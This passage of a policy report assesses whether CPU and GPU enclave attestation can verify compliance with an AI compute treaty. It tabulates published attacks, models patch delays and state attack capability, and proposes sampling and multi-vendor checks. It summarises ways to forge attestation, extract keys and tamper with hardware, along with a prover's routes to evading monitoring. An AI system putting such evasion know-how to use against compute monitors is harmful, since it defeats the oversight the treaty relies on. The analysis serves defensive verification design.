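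The method works because a GPU report does not identify the central processor that controls the GPU. The report's 64 measurements cover components such as firmware and settings, not the AI model or the program using it. A verifier relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to check the GPU and submit only approved work. To confirm that this software is running, the verifier relies on Intel's or AMD's key.

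*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* describes a partial fix, which is to place the GPU's report inside the report that the Intel processor signs. This prevents someone from pairing two genuine reports afterwards, but a forger with the Intel key can still put a borrowed GPU report inside a forged Intel one. A prover might not even need to borrow a report, because its own GPUs could accurately report their firmware while unapproved software sent them work.

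### A short list of breaks

The main independent study of confidential computing on GPUs, by Gu and colleagues, found leaks but no way to steal user data or forge an attestation report. They scanned about 4.2 million locations through which a host can read an H100's settings. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what these locations do.

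They also examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts control commands but not the queue information around them, so a hostile host could see when commands ran and might be able to repeat, reorder or omit some. Nvidia also did not protect the signal that confirms the GPU has erased freed memory. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, sends model weights and training data over a route that the researchers could not inspect because the relevant code is closed.

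Other work has found leaks in Nvidia hardware outside confidential mode. *PAGE404* (2026) studied a GPU divided between customers on the GH200, which combines a central processor and a Hopper GPU. A spy in one partition could tell with 94% accuracy which of ten programs was running in another. If a similar method worked in confidential mode, a prover could use it to recognise when an evaluation was under way.

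This list is shorter than those for Intel and AMD, but that is weak evidence that the GPUs are secure. Nvidia's confidential mode became generally available only in 2024, and researchers took three years from the release of SGX to extract its attestation key with Foreshadow. Researchers have also had limited access to the hardware: Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, and Yin and Wang had to return their B300 server before they had finished. Attacking the central processor has also been easier, so attackers have had less reason to look for a flaw in the GPU.

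Secrecy makes the missing results harder to interpret. Sardar and colleagues argue that closed implementations of attested TLS are probably more vulnerable than open ones, because outsiders cannot easily review them. The same may be true of Nvidia's firmware. On-package memory and replay protection on the link are advantages over server processors, and the GPU may be the stronger part of the system. But until outsiders can inspect the firmware, a verifier has no good basis for trusting a GPU's enclave more than the one on the Intel or AMD processor that controls it.

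## How often enclaves break and how long repairs take

Researchers have broken SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP several times each, so a verifier should expect more breaks during the life of a treaty. The damage depends on how often breaks occur and how long each one stays usable. The table lists sixteen major breaks published between 2018 and November 2026. The fix column gives the month the vendor first released a repair, which can be long before a machine receives it.

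| Break | Reported to vendor | Published | Vendor's first fix | Kind of fix | Hardware affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | January 2018 | August 2018 | August 2018 | Microcode and software | Intel Core with SGX |
| Plundervolt | June 2019 | December 2019 | December 2019 | Microcode and firmware | Intel Core with SGX |
| VoltPillager | March 2020 | November 2020 | None | None | Intel chips with SGX |
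| ÆPIC Leak | December 2021 | August 2022 | August 2022 | Microcode and enclave software | Several recent Intel generations |
| Downfall | August 2022 | August 2023 | August 2023 | Microcode | Intel Core, 6th to 11th generation, and related Xeons |
| CacheWarp | April 2023 | November 2023 | November 2023 | Microcode, Zen 3 only | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 |
| Microcode signature flaw | September 2024 | February 2025 | December 2024 | Microcode and firmware | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 |
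| RMPocalypse | February 2025 | October 2025 | By October 2025 | Firmware | AMD Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| TEE.fail | From April 2025 | October 2025 | None | New silicon needed | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 |
| StackWarp | By June 2025 | January 2026 | June 2025 | Microcode or firmware | AMD Zen 3 to Zen 5 with SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | April 2026 | November 2025 | Firmware | AMD Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
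| BreakFAST | September 2025 | May 2026 | November 2025 | Firmware | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5; Zen 3 in part |
| Staleus | September 2025 | June 2026 | November 2025 | Firmware | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| DDRop | Before September 2026 | September 2026 | None | New silicon needed | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 |
| Mior | By August 2026 | November 2026 | August 2026 | Firmware | AMD Zen 5; perhaps Zen 3 and Zen 4 |
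| SKYFALL | By August 2026 | November 2026 | August 2026 | Microcode | AMD EPYC servers |

Twelve of these breaks have a known reporting date, and their median time from report to publication is about eight months. Vendors fixed ten of the twelve, and the first fix came a median of six to seven months after the report.

AMD has become faster at preparing fixes. It had firmware ready for BreakFAST two months after XCA reported the attack, and more than five months before the details came out. Until 2023, vendors usually released a fix in the same month that researchers published. The gap between fix and publication is now longer, partly because of the academic calendar, since the ETH Zurich group presented its attacks at conferences in May, August and November. The gap helps cloud customers, because manufacturers can prepare updates while the attack is still secret. It helps less against a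 prover, which also receives the new firmware and can compare it with the old version to see what changed.

A single repair date can also mislead, because the same flaw may be fixed at different times on different chips. AMD released its fix for the microcode signature flaw on older servers in December 2024, but its target for Zen 5 servers was April 2025, two months after Google's researchers published the flaw.

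The table leaves out flaws that vendors find themselves. Thomas-Krenn's *Security Advisories for AMD-SB-3029* describes one in which an SEV-SNP virtual machine could reuse another's stored address translations. According to AMD's *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability*, AMD released firmware fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 5 servers in December 2024 and for Zen 4 servers in June 2025. It did not disclose the flaw until November 2025. AMD also found a flaw in the hardware that controls devices' access to memory, and published *IOMMU Write Buffer Vulnerability* (2026) about a year after the fix for embedded chips.

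### From the vendor to the machine

When Mior and SKYFALL became public in November 2026, AMD already had fixes for both, dated 12 August. New firmware for the secure processor fixed Mior, and new microcode fixed SKYFALL. But server makers build their BIOS updates from a larger package of platform firmware, and The Hacker News reported that AMD planned to deliver that package in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior. Owners who relied on BIOS updates therefore had no fix for Mior when the attack was published. Fixes for embedded chips would come later.

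Operators can sometimes avoid this wait by installing microcode separately. For StackWarp on most Zen 4 servers, AMD offered separate microcode in July 2025, five months before the platform firmware. For CacheWarp, AMD told operators to load the microcode before switching on SEV-SNP, so they had to stop any running enclaves first. A treaty could require operators to install microcode separately wherever that is faster.

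Board makers add their own delay. Between November and December 2025, AMD sent manufacturers a fix for a flaw that let someone with physical access run code on the secure processor. AMD fixed the flaw even though it considered the attack outside its threat model. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) listed 40 boards or groups of boards that needed a new BIOS, and the company was still testing the updates. Supermicro also warned that reinstalling firmware from before a 2024 patch could bring the flaw back, much like the rollback attacks on phones.

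The operator then has to repair its machines. When RMPocalypse became public, Microsoft was still repairing the AMD machines in its confidential cloud, according to The Hacker News (2025). A cloud company sometimes cannot complete a repair without its customers. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers had to patch their operating systems and fully stop and restart their virtual machines to be protected from three side channels on Zen 5 servers.

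Under a treaty, a prover that deliberately delayed a repair could blame the board maker for the delay, just as an honest prover could, and the verifier would have trouble telling the two provers apart.

### SGX.Fail and the systems that stayed vulnerable

*SoK: SGX.Fail, How Stuff Gets eXposed* (van Schaik and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of these delays. It sorts the known attacks on SGX by what they leak and who has to fix them. For six of the flaws, it also measures how long popular manufacturers took to release a BIOS update after each flaw was published. The typical delay was almost two months. Some products got the fix before publication, while others got it several months later or never.

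They then attacked two systems in use. The first was Secret, a blockchain network with a shared master key that can decrypt every private transaction back to the start of the chain. They bought a PC vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions, and extracted the key from their own machine. The TEE.fail researchers extracted it again three years later.

ÆPIC Leak and its attack code had been public since 9 August 2022. Secret stopped accepting new machines on 4 October, three days after the researchers confirmed that the attack worked. During those eight weeks, an attacker only had to register a vulnerable PC, which took no special skill. The PC then held an encrypted copy of the key, which the attacker could extract months or years later without contacting the network again. Secret's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze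 were potentially vulnerable, but this excludes anyone who deliberately hid that they were registering a vulnerable PC.

A verifier that sends keys to enclaves faces the same risk. If a prover's machine receives a key before a break is patched, the prover could extract the key and still have it after the patch. The verifier would have to replace the key, and anything already encrypted with it would remain exposed.

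The second system was PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs and uses SGX to protect the decryption keys. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted machines with outdated firmware because few people would update their BIOS to watch a film. The researchers extracted the attestation key from an unpatched Intel laptop chip that was vulnerable to Foreshadow. They then ran CyberLink's code outside SGX, used the key to sign their own reports, and received the disc keys from CyberLink's server.

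CyberLink knew that some of its users' machines were out of date and chose to keep those customers. Treaty officials could face similar pressure if rejecting unpatched machines meant shutting down thousands of a state's AI servers.

### Certifying repaired machines again

Intel replaces attestation keys after a repair as part of a process called trusted computing base recovery. It certifies the repaired machine's new keys, and from a set date its verification service stops rating unrepaired machines as fully trusted. Whoever receives a machine's attestation report then decides whether to accept the machine if it is outdated, as CyberLink did.

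Intel deliberately lets unpatched machines keep passing as trusted for a time, so that manufacturers can issue updates. Researchers reported ÆPIC Leak in December 2021, and Intel at first planned to end this grace period for machines on its older attestation system by 7 March 2023, seven months after publication. After van Schaik and colleagues disclosed their findings, Intel moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines, but the grace period for popular servers and desktops lasted until January 2023. A treaty could set an earlier cut-off if its verifier could read the firmware version directly instead of relying on Intel's rating.

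AMD's reports make this possible because they show the firmware version. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum version for each server generation, and a verifier can enforce that minimum on the day the document is published. Other repairs show up as a single bit in the report.

But the verifier needs AMD to publish the right values and leave them in place. AMD added the values for StackWarp in late February 2026, six weeks after announcing the flaw and seven months after releasing the separate microcode. AMD (2026) removed the BreakFAST values from its notice in September, four months after publishing the notice, and gave no reason. The fixes for BreakFAST and Fabricked came in the same firmware packages, so the Fabricked values might serve as a substitute, but it is unclear from the notices whether every machine showing those values has both repairs.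 A treaty that relies on attestation should require vendors to publish a reliable test for every repair.

Home PCs were the slowest SGX machines to be patched, because their owners rarely update the BIOS. Intel left SGX out of new Core processors for PCs from the 11th generation, released in 2021, and kept it on Xeon servers. This reduced the number of new home PCs with SGX but did nothing for those already sold. It also means that researchers now need a server to test current SGX, whereas Foreshadow, Plundervolt and the attack on Secret all worked on cheaper, ordinary PCs.

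### How much of the time is a break open?

A simple model shows how the rate of breaks and the length of repairs combine. Suppose breaks arise at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each stays usable for L years on average. At any moment, the average number of open breaks is λL. If the breaks are independent, the chance that none is open is exp(−λL), so the share of time with at least one open is

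1 − exp(−λL)

With two breaks a year that each last nine months, λL is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is 0.22, at least one break is open 78% of the time. Only the average duration matters, so the result is the same if some breaks last a week and others two years, provided they average nine months.

These inputs roughly match the record. Sixteen breaks in just under nine years is 1.8 a year. The median of six to seven months for the vendor's first fix, plus almost two months for board makers, gives eight or nine months. Other values give very different results:

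| Breaks per year | Each open for 2 months | Each open for 9 months | Each open for 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 53% | 78% |
| 2 | 28% | 78% | 95% |
| 4 | 49% | 95% | Over 99% |

The exposed periods would also be long. At two breaks a year, an exposed period in the model lasts (exp(λL) − 1)/λ on average, or about 21 months, because a new break often arrives before the last one closes. A period with no open breaks lasts 1/λ on average, or six months.

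The rate and the share depend heavily on which breaks are counted. Only eight of the sixteen let attackers forge an attestation report or steal an attestation key. Counting only those lowers the rate to about one a year and the share to 53%. A treaty that allowed only AMD processors would face a higher rate, since the table lists nine software attacks on them in the three years from November 2023. With three breaks a year lasting nine months each, the share would be 89%. Allowing both vendors would not reduce the risk if the prover could choose whichever was broken at the time.

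The weakest assumption is that breaks are independent of each other. The ETH Zurich group reported Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus within about two months, and AMD fixed all three with the same firmware packages. On Zen 4, the three repair periods add up to nine or ten months, but they overlap and so cover only about four calendar months. If breaks always came in groups of three that opened and closed together, two breaks a year would mean a new group every 18 months, and the share of time with at least one break open would drop from 78% to 39%.

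Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It counts a break as starting when researchers report the flaw, but the flaw is in the chip from the beginning. RMPocalypse affected every SEV-SNP generation since 2021, so a state that found it early could have used it for about four years. The model also assumes that every break is repaired, but TEE.fail and DDRop have no fix on existing servers. A prover free to install an interposer has therefore had a working attack since October 2025, whatever the value of λ. The 78% estimate covers only software attacks, and it applies only if inspectors or seals can keep the prover away from the memory bus.

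A treaty can do little to reduce the rate of breaks, but it could shorten L. If the verifier rejected every machine that lacked a fix and cut the average to two months, the share at two breaks a year would be 28%. Getting to two months would require vendors to repair flaws as quickly as AMD repaired BreakFAST, and the board maker and operator to add almost no delay. The parties could prepare by limiting monitored data centres to a few board models whose makers agree to a deadline for fixes.

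### Better chips or more researchers?

Newer chips block some older attacks. Zen 4 was not found to be vulnerable to CacheWarp, and Intel's newest server chips were free of the Downfall flaw when it became public. Zen 5's ciphertext hiding and shielded performance counters address leaks that researchers had found, according to AMD's notice *SNPeek* (2026). The notice lists Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers as affected and refers their users to safer programming practices, so the improvement mainly benefits buyers of new hardware.

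Complete breaks have continued on new chips, however. Seven of the nine software attacks on AMD in the table are known to affect Zen 5, AMD's newest generation at the time of each attack. SKYFALL exploited gaps in AMD's repair for flaws published 16 months earlier. DDRop worked on DDR5 servers that had resisted the older address tricks.

Some of the recent increase certainly comes from research effort. One group at ETH Zurich developed RMPocalypse and all four attacks on the Infinity Fabric, and might have found some of them years earlier if it had started sooner. Researchers also turn to new products as customers adopt them. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) added three named attacks in its January 2024 edition and four in its February 2025 edition, the first to cover TDX.

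Raw counts of security notices are even harder to interpret. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published more than 50 notices in November 2026, covering over 200 flaws. Some were critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, but many were in AMD's graphics products. A high count can result from poor engineering or from a vendor looking hard for its own mistakes. AMD found some of the flaws internally, which suggests that the count partly reflects such searching.

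A better test is whether fully updated machines of the newest generation resist attack for longer than their predecessors did, given similar scrutiny. Nobody has published the hours spent attacking each design, so no one can make that comparison properly. SEV-SNP would not do well in a rough comparison, since the attacks published in 2026 forged attestation reports or exposed enclave memory on AMD's fifth-generation server chips. There is clearer evidence that repairs have become faster. AMD's first fixes for the flaws reported in August and September 2025 took two to four months, compared with seven months for Foreshadow and a year for Downfall.

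## What published breaks reveal about state capability

The repair figures cover only reported breaks. A state that broke an enclave to evade a treaty would not report it, so outsiders have to infer what it can do from what others have done. They usually treat university research as a lower bound on state capability. Small teams broke these chips, sometimes with equipment that cost less than a laptop. A state has more money, staff, equipment and secrecy, so it can do at least as much.

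It is hard to dispute that states can carry out attacks that are already public. DDRop's designs and code are published, and a state's engineers could follow them. But the argument that states have more money and staff than researchers often has to support two stronger claims: that states find breaks before researchers do, and that they can use them on thousands of monitored machines without the verifier noticing. Greater resources do not establish either claim.

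### What a state can spend

RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity. It introduced them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study of how AI companies could prevent the theft of their models.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
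| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber power | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Most published attacks on enclaves would probably fall around OC3, since they took a few skilled people some months and cost far more in wages than in equipment. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Apart from the insiders in OC3, the OC levels mostly describe attackers who have to break into an organisation. A prover already controls the building, the hypervisor and the machine, so it could do more with the same budget.

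RAND gives two reasons why known attacks understate what states can do. Many of the national security experts it consulted said most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also keep teams and tools between operations, so the next attack costs them much less than the first. But the experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, and side channels were among the most disputed topics.

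A leaked American budget suggests that routine work gets more modest resources. The Intercept (2015) reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that one project to defeat commercial security products had $35 million and more than 200 staff in 2012. It aimed to develop new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. If one year's resources covered all 50, each product would have had about $700,000 and four people, no more than a university group might have. A state's advantage would then come mainly from covering many targets at once and from giving extra resources to a few priorities, which would presumably include evading a major AI treaty.

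### Government work on Apple and TPM chips

The same documents describe an annual CIA-sponsored conference, the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, where government researchers shared ways to defeat security hardware. Tripwire, a security company, compared it to the hacker conference DEF CON without responsible disclosure.

Two presentations in 2011 described attempts to extract a key from Apple's A4 chip. Every device with that chip used the same key to decrypt its start-up firmware, so analysts who had the key could search the firmware for flaws that would work on the whole product line. *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor* describes trying to work out the key from the chip's electromagnetic emissions during encryption. *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor* describes trying to find it by taking the chip apart.

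Both abstracts report progress but not success in obtaining the key. They also state that American intelligence agencies were "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them public, and that Apple kept fixing them. This is evidence against a large secret stock of breaks, at least for Apple products in 2011. But the presenters had a reason to stress the shortage, since they were proposing a way around it.

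An abstract from the previous year reports results from attacks on Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which store a computer's keys. *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (published by The Intercept, 2015) describes attacks on TPMs from five manufacturers using several publicly known methods. It also describes an unpublished attack on RSA that revealed private-key information from a single recording of the chip's activity. In some tests, the researchers measured the signals while the TPM was still on the motherboard. A former Microsoft engineer, quoted by the chip designer Rambus, said an attacker could do this without leaving evidence.

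The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the documents contained little hard information (*Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, 2015), and they do not show whether anyone used these attacks in the field. They do support the lower-bound argument for side channels, because government researchers used the same methods as academics and in at least one case had something academics had not published.

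### An undocumented feature in the iPhone

Operation Triangulation was a spying campaign that used four flaws unknown to Apple. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered it after noticing suspicious traffic from iPhones on its office network. By then the attackers could bypass a hardware defence that protects the most sensitive parts of the operating system's memory.

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) of Kaspersky found that the attack wrote data, a destination address and a short check code to a set of hardware registers. The chip then wrote the data to that address without applying the memory protection. Apple's firmware did not use these registers, and the researchers found no mention of them in the firmware, the published source code or the files that describe each device's hardware. The feature was present in five generations of Apple chips.

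Another researcher, Hector Martin, later recognised the check code as an error-correcting code, which suggests that Apple built the feature to test the cache. Larin and colleagues think the attackers could have found it by experiment, but they would have had to work out where the registers were, what each one did and in what order to use them. The attackers might instead have had inside information. Universities can also find such features by experiment, as CISPA's researchers did when they tried registers and found the undocumented setting behind StackWarp. But a state has a much better chance than a university of getting a chip's internal documents through spies or pressure.

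Nobody has established who ran Triangulation. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) identifies an updated version of one of the Triangulation exploits in Coruna, a toolkit for hacking iPhones. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) attributes the toolkit to the United States. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) notes that two former employees of the American military contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch the company had developed at least part of it. This is evidence about who wrote the code, but any of several governments could have been the customer who used it against Kaspersky.

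Coruna later reached Russian government spies and then Chinese criminals, though it is unclear how. A state therefore cannot count on keeping its tools secret. But these tools became public after attackers sent them to other people's phones. A prover attacking its own servers would not have to send anything outside the building, so its main worry would be an insider who talked or sold the method. A former L3Harris executive sold exploits to a Russian company, according to TechCrunch, and Coruna may have been among them.

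### How long a secret flaw lasts

A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not know about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, though a quarter stayed secret for less than 18 months and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a typical stockpile within a year.

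If each flaw independently had a 5.7% chance of being disclosed in a year, a state with ten of them would have a 56% chance of losing none that year (0.943¹⁰ = 0.56). Ablon warned at the Black Hat conference that the rediscovery rate can change significantly with the period examined. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that the data came from a single supplier, which the researchers did not name.

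These flaws were in software, and hardware flaws may last for more or less time. They may last longer because a chip's circuits stay the same until the owner replaces the chip, whereas programmers sometimes remove a software flaw by accident when they rewrite the code around it. RMPocalypse was present in AMD's chips for about four years before researchers reported it. Hardware flaws may also be found sooner, because researchers often crowd into the same area after a major discovery. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives the software example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for three years and then was found twice within days. Similarly, two teams separately reported Foreshadow to Intel in the same month.

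Published breaks also reduce what a state can do. When the ETH Zurich group reported its attacks on the Infinity Fabric, any state already using them could no longer do so on machines that received the fixes. A long list of published flaws can mean that fewer secret ones remain, although the AMD record gives little sign that researchers are running out of flaws to find.

### Opening the chip

A state's clearest advantage over most universities is its access to laboratories that can take chips apart. Chipmakers use the same equipment to find out why a product failed. The main techniques are:

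- **Decapping** removes the packaging, usually with acid or by grinding, so that the silicon is exposed.
- **Microprobing** places very fine needles on the chip's internal wires to read the signals on them while the chip runs.
- **Laser fault injection** shines light on selected transistors to change a bit. Infrared light passes through silicon, so the attacker can often work from the back of the chip and avoid the layers of wiring on the front.
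- **Focused-ion-beam editing** uses a stream of charged atoms to cut wires or deposit new ones. It can disconnect an alarm circuit or bring a buried signal to the surface for a probe.

In 2010, one person, former US Army security specialist Chris Tarnovsky, opened a chip from a family used in TPMs and recorded the data passing along its internal wires. *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) cites an estimate that as many as 100 million computers contained TPMs. Tarnovsky put the cost of the laboratory equipment at about $200,000. The manufacturer, Infineon, replied that the chip was obsolete and that its newer designs encrypted data on the internal wires.

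The equipment is a one-off cost, but each chip needs skilled work and may not survive it. Researchers rarely publish how many chips they ruin. Suppose an attack takes a laboratory two weeks per chip and works one time in five. To get keys for 1,250 servers, the prover would need 6,250 attempts, or about 240 years of laboratory time. It would also have to do this before declaring its machines, because afterwards it would have only one try at each registered processor. With one try each, it would get about 250 keys and have to explain why 1,000 servers no longer worked.

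Ansari reaches the same conclusion without putting numbers on it, and considers editing or probing thousands of chips economically implausible even for a very capable state. But a prover could avoid that work if many chips shared a secret. Extracting the Apple key would have justified destroying many phones, and every affected AMD chip used the same key to protect microcode updates. Current attestation keys are unique to each machine, which prevents this. But a prover can get those keys much faster with a memory interposer, which can extract one in under 45 minutes without opening the processor.

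### Stealing keys and pressing vendors

A state may find it easier to attack the companies around the chip than the chip itself. The Intercept reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stole large numbers of the keys that protect mobile phone calls. Gemalto later said the intrusions had probably happened but could not have led to a massive theft of keys. If a state stole similar secrets from a chip vendor, such as the seeds AMD stores for cloud companies' attestation keys, it could sign valid reports for machines it had never touched.

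States can also tamper with hardware on its way to the customer. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document describing how agency staff intercepted shipments of servers and network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on. *Der Spiegel* had already published an NSA catalogue of such implants from about 2008. One attached to the debugging interface of processors in Dell servers. Another was a USB plug with a hidden radio, priced at about $1 million for 50. RAND notes that a $180 cable can now give an attacker full remote control of a device, so in this case the public market took years to match the state.

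Under a treaty, both parties would have to worry about tampering with delivered hardware. An American agency could alter servers bound for China, and a prover could alter monitoring equipment that the verifier had shipped to its data centre. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the most serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacturing would affect an entire production run.

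A government might also order a vendor to help. In 2015, according to The Intercept, the United States denounced a Chinese attempt to make technology companies install backdoors for Chinese intelligence, while the FBI was calling for a law requiring Apple and others to build products that government agencies could access. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company had never created a backdoor for any government. To compromise an enclave, a government might only need to order the vendor to sign one altered firmware file. If the vendor had to keep the order secret, the verifier could not tell whether the vendor had complied.

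### What AI changes

AI systems can now find software flaws and write working exploits, so an attack requires less expert labour. A prover with 10,000 AI chips could use many copies of such a system to search its own servers' firmware for flaws. It could also use them to work out which flaws each new firmware release fixed, and perhaps produce an attack before other machines received the fix.

The gain from using AI is probably smaller for flaws in the silicon, where an attacker has to run experiments on real chips. GlitchLab has automated part of that work, but only on embedded devices. In a search of AMD's Infinity Fabric, an AI system might choose more promising settings to try than a person would, but it would still have to wait for the server to restart after each crash.

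Vendors can use AI too, and they have the source code and circuit designs that outsiders lack. Flaws may therefore stay secret for less time than in Ablon and Bogart's data, which ended in 2016. But finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can fix it. Finding another weakness in deterministic memory encryption would not help the owners of existing servers, because only new chips can change the encryption.

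### From one machine to a data centre

A laboratory demonstration has to work only once, but a prover might need its attack to work on every server for years. If an attack has an independent 99.9% chance of going unnoticed on each server, the prover has only a 29% chance of going unnoticed on all 1,250. At 99.99% per server, that chance rises to 88%. To have a 95% chance, the prover would need an attack that is detected on fewer than one server in 24,000.

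Some published attacks are far too unreliable to go unnoticed on a monitored server. The voltage glitch on AMD's Zen 3 needed an average of about 775 attempts, each with a restart, and that many restarts would attract attention. Other attacks might be nearly reliable enough. Fabricked forged attestation in every attempt, and a prover could practise on identical servers until it had found most of the ways an attack fails. A stolen key avoids the problem almost entirely, because the prover can do the unreliable work in private and then sign reports that look normal.

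Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by capability. Commercial actors mostly exploit weak firmware and licence checks. Well-resourced groups outside government can also use power analysis and voltage glitches, and states can add the full range of laboratory attacks. Ansari argues that hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers, and applies the tamper-evident standard to states. But some of the attacks states would use leave no evidence on the hardware. KU Leuven says this is true of Battering RAM, and the government researchers who measured TPMs from outside the chip may not have left any evidence either.

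### What a verifier may assume

A verifier facing a major power should assume that the prover can carry out every published attack, including the interposer attacks, that its machines do not demonstrably block. It should also assume that the prover can open a small number of chips, and treat any secret shared by many chips as lost. If the prover had sole access to the machines before the first inspection, it may already have copied their attestation keys.

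Whether the prover also has an unpublished break is more a matter of judgement. No public document shows a state breaking a server enclave. But government researchers had an unpublished attack on TPMs in 2010, somebody found a hidden way to attack five generations of Apple's chips, and university groups keep finding new flaws in AMD and Intel chips. A verifier should plan for the prover to have at least one such break for part of the treaty's life. It does not have to assume that the prover can open thousands of processors, or run an unreliable attack across a monitored data centre for years without a visible failure.

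A verifier that overestimates the prover's capability pays for inspections and extra checks it did not need, while one that underestimates it may accept false reports for years.

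## Verification that survives broken enclaves

A treaty could still work if the prover sometimes broke the enclaves, as long as doing so did not let it cheat for long undetected. Cryptographers have formalized a version of this standard.

### Making detection likely

Protocol designers traditionally planned for one of two opponents. A semi-honest opponent follows the rules but learns what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. Protection against only semi-honest opponents is too weak for a treaty, but protecting against malicious ones takes more computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell introduced a middle case, the covert adversary, which will cheat but wants to avoid detection. They thought this described many companies and governments, because exposure would damage their reputations.

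Their definition uses a deterrence factor, ε. A protocol meets the standard if it catches any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. A cheater who isn't caught may learn everything it wanted. In their example, one party sends two scrambled copies of an agreed calculation, and the receiver opens one at random to check it and uses the other. A sender who tampers with one copy has a 50% chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. If the sender provides ten copies and the receiver opens nine, ε is 9/10.

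The required size of ε depends on the penalty. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya gives the rule that the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure should exceed the expected gain. If the prover would lose four times what it hopes to gain, any chance of detection above 25% is enough. If it would lose only half of what it hopes to gain, even certain detection would not deter it. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might therefore accept a very high risk of detection.

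### What sampling can find

Suppose a share p of the prover's records break the rules. The verifier checks n records at random, and every check of a bad record reveals the violation. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 95% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 checks all come back clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the records are violations. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. These limits don't depend on the total number of records, so a data centre with a billion records needs no more checks than one with a million.

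Sampling works much better against sustained cheating than against a brief violation. If a prover hid 100 forbidden jobs among 10 million in one day, a verifier that checked 3,000 jobs would have only a 3% chance of finding one. If both continued at that rate every day for a year, the verifier would almost certainly find at least one.

The formula overstates the chance of detection if checks can miss violations. If each check of a bad record reveals the violation with probability s, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − ps)^n. With 1% of records in violation and 300 checks, lowering s from 100% to 10% cuts that chance from 95% to 26%. If the prover uses broken enclaves to sign false reports about forbidden work, the verifier sees only a valid signature and the name of an approved model, so s is zero and checking more reports does not raise the chance of detection.

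Each check therefore needs some evidence from a source other than the prover's broken enclaves. The verifier could require enclaves from several vendors to agree, or collect evidence outside the processors.

### Splitting trust across vendors

*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that splits trust in this way. It lets users of the messaging service Signal who lose their phones recover a secret key with a PIN. The system divides the information needed to recover the key among Intel SGX enclaves at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves at Google and Amazon's own Nitro enclaves. An attacker who breaks two of the three still cannot recover the key. Recovery takes 365 milliseconds, and the servers cost a quarter of a US cent per user per year. Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users by July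 2024.

Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to have working breaks for all three at once, because vendors patch many flaws quickly. A simple formula shows how much depends on that assumption. Let b be the probability that the prover can currently break one vendor's enclaves, and let k be the number of vendors whose enclaves must all agree. If breaks are independent, the prover can break all of them with probability b^k. But a single attack may also work on every vendor's enclaves. If the probability of that is c, the probability of total failure is

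c + (1 − c)b^k

Of the sixteen breaks counted earlier, about one a year let attackers forge attestation or steal an attestation key. If these breaks are split evenly between Intel and AMD, and each stays open for nine months, b is about 30%.

| Vendors that must agree | c = 0 | c = 10% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 65% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 55% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% | 51% |

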